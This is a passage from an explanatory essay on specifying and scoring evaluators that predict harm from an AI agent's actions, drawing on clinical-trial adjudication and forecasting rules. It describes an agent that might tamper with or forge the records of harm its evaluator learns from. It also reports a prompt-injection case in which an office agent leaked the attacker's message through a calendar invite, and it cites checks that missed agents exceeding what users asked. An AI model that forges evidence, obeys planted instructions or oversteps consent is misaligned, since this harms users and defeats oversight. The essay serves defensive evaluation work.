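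Bengio and colleagues partly address this with a cautious guardrail, which blocks an action if it is too dangerous under any credible theory. If the cut-off for credibility is low enough, both theories very probably stay above it until the recording fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering.

The answer is partial for several reasons. The definition of harm has to include tampering. A low cut-off makes the guardrail extremely cautious, and in the slot-machine experiment it rejected almost every action. The guarantee covers only the time before the first failure, and ordinary mistakes count as failures. With a miss rate of 20%, a fifth of harms are labelled "harmless" even without tampering, and each of these labels is evidence against the theory that 1s mean real harm.

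Scientist AI, the design in the later paper by Bengio and colleagues, would handle ordinary labelling mistakes better because it would treat a label as a claim rather than a fact. Whenever someone makes a claim, the system must consider the claim's truth as one possible explanation for why they made it. It can then treat a label that wrongly denies harm as evidence about the labeller, and still keep the theory that harm occurred.

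Even so, the labels alone do not settle the matter. Bengio and colleagues expect real facts to be favored because one fact can explain many sources at once. A deleted database would explain an error message, a repair invoice and a customer's complaint. They present this as an assumption that needs testing. The assumption seems reasonable for clumsy errors but weaker for an agent that could forge all three. They also concede that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it has worked out internally rather than what would appear in its training data. Some of what a model has learned may never appear in a statement that anyone can query.

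An evaluator that predicts harm and one that predicts records of harm will get identical scores on every case where the record is right. To tell them apart, engineers must create cases where the record is wrong, for example by deleting files in a test system with logging switched off. They can then ask each evaluator for the probability that files were lost and the probability that the log shows a loss. An evaluator that assigns both a low probability has probably learned to predict the log.

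## A worked specification for an evaluator of a software agent

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its files, email, databases and cloud servers. An evaluator estimates the probability of harm before each of the agent's next 10,000 actions, and the company wants to know whether to trust the evaluator to block actions later. During the trial the evaluator blocks nothing, so every action has an outcome.

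The company can model its rules on documents from clinical trials and forecasting. A trial's charter defines what counts as an event, which records the committee judging outcomes should consult and how it should settle disagreements. Applied Clinical Trials' *Endpoint Adjudication of Events Charter Template* (2016) also covers late evidence: if a hospital resubmits a case, the committee judges it again and the new verdict replaces the old one. Metaculus compares a question's resolution criteria to a legal contract, because two forecasters who read them carefully should be predicting the same thing. It marks a question "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened and "annulled" if one of the question's assumptions failed, and it scores neither. Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* give the site "sole and absolute discretion" over resolutions.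 Such discretion is reasonable for a neutral organizer but not for a company testing an evaluator it may want to use.

Here is a specification along the same lines, with invented amounts and dates.

| Part | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An action by the agent causes a loss to the company or a customer. One action is one command, with every script and program it starts. | A guardrail allows or blocks whole commands. |
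| Baseline | The state the systems would have been in without the command, judged from the last snapshot before it. Damage already under way does not count. | Blocking the command would have left this state. |
| Minor harm | Staff need at least an hour to undo the effect, or the loss is $100 to $9,999. | Smaller errors are not worth blocking. |
| Serious harm | A loss of $10,000 or more, permanent loss of business data, or confidential data reaching anyone outside the company. | The company would stop the agent to prevent any of these. |
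| Causal link | The log shows that the command itself changed, deleted, sent or spent what was lost. If several commands did, the last one counts. | Each loss counts only once. |
| Time window | Action in March 2027, loss by 30 April, evidence by 31 July, all in UTC. | Losses that come to light late still count. |
| Evidence | The agent's log, system snapshots, bank statements and repair records. | The agent has no permission to alter them. |
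| Edge cases | An action that an employee approved still counts. So does money recovered later. Damage inside a test system does not. | These cases are the likeliest to cause arguments. |
| Missing evidence | The case is "undetermined". The scorer leaves it out, then repeats the scoring with all such cases as harmless and again as serious. | Leaving them out could hide harms. |
| Resolver | Two outside engineers judge each case separately, without seeing the forecasts. A third decides if they disagree. | None of them gains from a good or bad score. |
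| Labelling plan | Two AI judges from different developers label every action, and "harm" from either is enough. The engineers examine every recorded harm and a random 1,000 of the other actions, at most 40 per sitting. | People can't read 10,000 logs carefully. |
| Scoring rule | The evaluator gives one probability for any harm and one for serious harm. Its score is the sum of the two Brier scores, after correction for label errors. | An honest forecast does best, and errors at either level show up. |

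### Where the rules could have been different

The company could have taken its severity levels from an existing scale. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades an agent's actions from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a series of increasingly harmful actions). The grade depends on whether the action can be undone, whether it reaches other people and whether it gives anyone new access. In one experiment, attackers hid instructions in material that an office agent read. Removing dangerous tools, including email, cut the attacks' measured success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one of 55 runs the agent still delivered the attacker's message by inviting the attacker to a calendar event, which the benchmark missed because it checked only for an email. To avoid missing harm in this way, the specification above refers to data "reaching anyone outside the company" by any route.

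Owiredu-Ashley's scale is good for a quick first label, but it grades actions by type, not by the loss they cause. An attacker who gets the agent to share a lunch menu reaches L5, while one who gets it to delete the user's only copy of the year's accounts reaches L3. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a simpler scale, which assigns 0 to a harmless formatting error, 50 to closing a program by mistake and 100 to deleting critical files.

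Whether an action can be undone also depends on the company's backups. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) rates the irreversibility of writing to a file at 0.10 if the file has version control and 0.60 if it doesn't, and advises users to adjust these defaults for their own systems. The specification avoids the need for such ratings by using the time staff actually took to undo the effect.

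The dollar thresholds have to suit whoever bears the loss. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* classifies a loss of $10,000 to $1 million as "minor", which makes sense for risks to a whole society but not to a small company.

The deadlines are arbitrary, but a fixed date at least applies equally to every evaluator. Deadlines in medicine are arbitrary too. *2017 Cardiovascular and Stroke Endpoint Definitions for Clinical Trials* (Hicks, Mahaffey and colleagues, 2018) attributes a death to a heart attack if it occurs within 30 days of the attack and results from its immediate consequences, and calls the 30-day limit "necessarily arbitrary".

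The specification attributes harm to the last command in the chain of events that led to it, whereas Hicks and colleagues recommend attributing a death to the disease that started the chain. They also warn that reviewers often interpret such chains differently. The specification uses the last command because a log shows clearly which command wiped a database, but often not what started the chain. The drawback is that if the agent copies a password with one command and wipes the database with another, an evaluator that warned only about the first gets no credit.

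AI judges have trouble with such chains too. Owiredu-Ashley had three judges grade 188 runs. They agreed closely (alpha of 0.91), but all of them gave L4 to the three runs that should have been L6.

Undetermined cases need a rule before the results are in. Hicks and colleagues note that many trials count every death of unknown cause as cardiovascular, and that a large number of such deaths can hide a real difference between two treatments. Undetermined cases could hide a difference between two evaluators in the same way, so the specification requires the extra scores.

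Trials also differ in how reviewers reach a verdict. Under the protocol for *Aspirin to target arterial events in chronic kidney disease (ATTACK)*, two reviewers discuss each case, and a chair decides if they can't agree. Under this specification, reviewers judge each case separately, as in *Retrospective analysis of arterial occlusive events in the PACE trial*, so that the scorer can measure how often they agree.

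The limit of 40 cases per sitting is a guess based on a study of people who approve an agent's commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Engineers who investigate outcomes will probably be much more careful than these testers, but they will also get tired.

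The specification includes the random sample because a "harmless" label is correct only if nothing bad happened, which is hard to establish. Bosse and colleagues found that their AI resolvers struggled most with questions that involved searching a database or confirming that an obscure event had not occurred.

### Two evaluators, two readings and two sets of labels

Serious harm is probably rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that 0.8% of 998,481 agent actions appeared irreversible, and many of those, such as emails to customers, presumably harmed nobody. The harm rates in this example may therefore be a little high.

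Suppose 50 of the 10,000 actions cause serious harm and another 70 cause minor harm, so 120 cause some harm. The AI judges' labels have a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and a miss rate of 10%, both for serious harm and for any harm. The judges correctly identify 45 of the 50 seriously harmful actions, but they also record serious harm for about 50 of the other 9,950, for a total of 95. For any harm, they record 108 real cases and 49 false ones, for a total of 157.

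Evaluator A always estimates a 0.5% probability of harm and evaluator B always estimates 1.2%, whichever definition of harm is used. Evaluator C estimates 0.5% for serious harm and 1.2% for any harm, so it is right under both definitions. The table shows each evaluator's total squared error over all 10,000 actions, which is the Brier score times 10,000 (lower is better). The ± figures are standard errors, which measure the typical variation between batches of 10,000 actions.

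| Reading | Labels | Harms | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Raw | 95 ± 10 | 94.30 | 94.16 | 94.30 | B |
| Serious harm | Corrected | 50 ± 11 | 49.75 | 50.24 | 49.75 | A and C |
| Any harm | Raw | 157 ± 12 | 155.68 | 154.67 | 154.67 | B and C |
| Any harm | Corrected | 120 ± 14 | 119.05 | 118.56 | 118.56 | B and C |

A scores better than B only if "harm" means serious harm and the scorer corrects the labels. The two score equally at 85 harms, halfway between the 50 that A predicts and the 120 that B predicts. The true number of serious harms is well below 85, but false alarms raise the uncorrected count above 85.

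B's win on the raw serious-harm labels is weak. A count of 95 is only one standard error above the break-even point of 85, so A would win about one batch in seven even without the correction. The corrected results are firmer, since 50 is about three standard errors below the break-even point and 120 is two and a half above it. Those standard errors are 11 and 14, and would be 7 and 11 with perfect labels.

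The standard errors assume that harms are independent, but one faulty script that runs 20 times could violate this. They also treat the labels' error rates as known. A stays ahead on serious harm as long as the true false-alarm rate is above about 0.2%. Confirming this would take more than a thousand known harmless actions, because a thousand would produce about five false alarms, which is consistent with any rate from 0.16% to 1.2%.

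Examining the 95 recorded serious harms is much more informative. The engineers would confirm about 45. If they found no serious harm among the random 1,000 actions, up to about 30 could still be missing from the record. The total would then be at most about 75, and A would still win. At 13 minutes a case, the average for the expert in Bosse and colleagues' study, the whole plan would take each engineer about 250 hours.

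### When severity levels settle the argument

Every serious harm is also a harm, so the narrow reading falls within the broad one. An evaluator that states a probability for each level therefore covers both readings, and nobody has to decide which one "harm" means. If A and B use their single figures for both levels, each has a total corrected score of 168.80, and C has 168.31. C matches the better of the two at each level, so it would come first whatever weights the company gave the levels.

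Severity levels don't make up for bad labels, though. With the raw labels, the totals are 249.98 for A, 248.83 for B and 248.97 for C, so B beats A, which is right about everything. C would also be useless as a guardrail, as any constant forecast would.

Some definitions of harm overlap without either containing the other. Anthropic had a model grade flagged sessions of its coding agent from 0 to 10 on severity and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. One manager might count any serious damage as harm, even if an employee asked for it, while another might count any change that nobody asked for, even a trivial one. Here are invented counts for 10,000 actions.

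| | Someone asked for it | Nobody asked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage | 20 | 30 |
| No serious damage | 9,860 | 90 |

The first manager counts 50 harms and the second counts 120, but they agree on only 30. A single severity scale would require ranking a requested deletion of production data against an unrequested change to a scratch file, which the managers disagree about.

The evaluator can instead give three probabilities: 0.2% for outcomes that only the first manager calls harm, 0.3% for outcomes that both call harm, and 0.9% for outcomes that only the second calls harm. The first two add up to 0.5%, the answer for the first manager, and the last two add up to 1.2%, the answer for the second. If one manager's reading of harm falls entirely within the other's, one of the three groups is empty and the evaluator needs to give only two figures.

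Anthropic counted only harm that was both unrequested and at level 7 or above. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in which an automated check approved actions. The comparison could differ if requested damage also counted.

Consent is also harder to label than damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

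Cardiologists have a similar problem with heart attacks that occur during a procedure. One definition requires a moderate rise in a blood marker plus other evidence, and another accepts a very large rise alone, so a patient can meet either without the other. *Periprocedural Myocardial Infarction following Elective Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* describes a trial comparing bypass surgery with stents in which the result depended heavily on the definition. Under the first definition, 25.8% of surgery patients and 37.5% of stent patients had a major event within five years. Under the second, the figures were 36.6% and 38.4%.

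### Checks for someone else's validation report

A reader who can't relabel the cases can still look for these symptoms.

- **File searches and other read-only actions have almost the same recorded harm rate as deletions.** Most of the recorded harms may be false alarms. Ask how many of them a person has confirmed.
- **The Brier score is very low, but the report gives no base rate.** Harm may simply be rare. Ask for the base rate b and compare the score with b(1 − b).
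- **The evaluator made more forecasts than the report scores.** Blocked actions or cases with missing logs may have dropped out. Ask for the score with all of them as harmless, and again with all of them as harmful.
- **Thousands of cases include none that are undetermined.** The resolver may be accepting weak evidence. Ask which sources the rules exclude.
- **An error rate has no sample size.** It may be very imprecise. Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 52 actions, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.
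- **All the harms come from cases that a monitor flagged.** The record leaves out whatever the monitor missed. Ask for a random sample of unflagged cases.
- **The harm rate drops to zero after the agent loses a tool.** The test may cover only that tool, as in the case of the calendar invitation. Ask whether the criteria describe an effect or a particular command.
- **The resolution criteria are undated, or newer than the forecasts.** Someone may have picked the reading that favored one evaluator. Ask for the scores under the other plausible readings.
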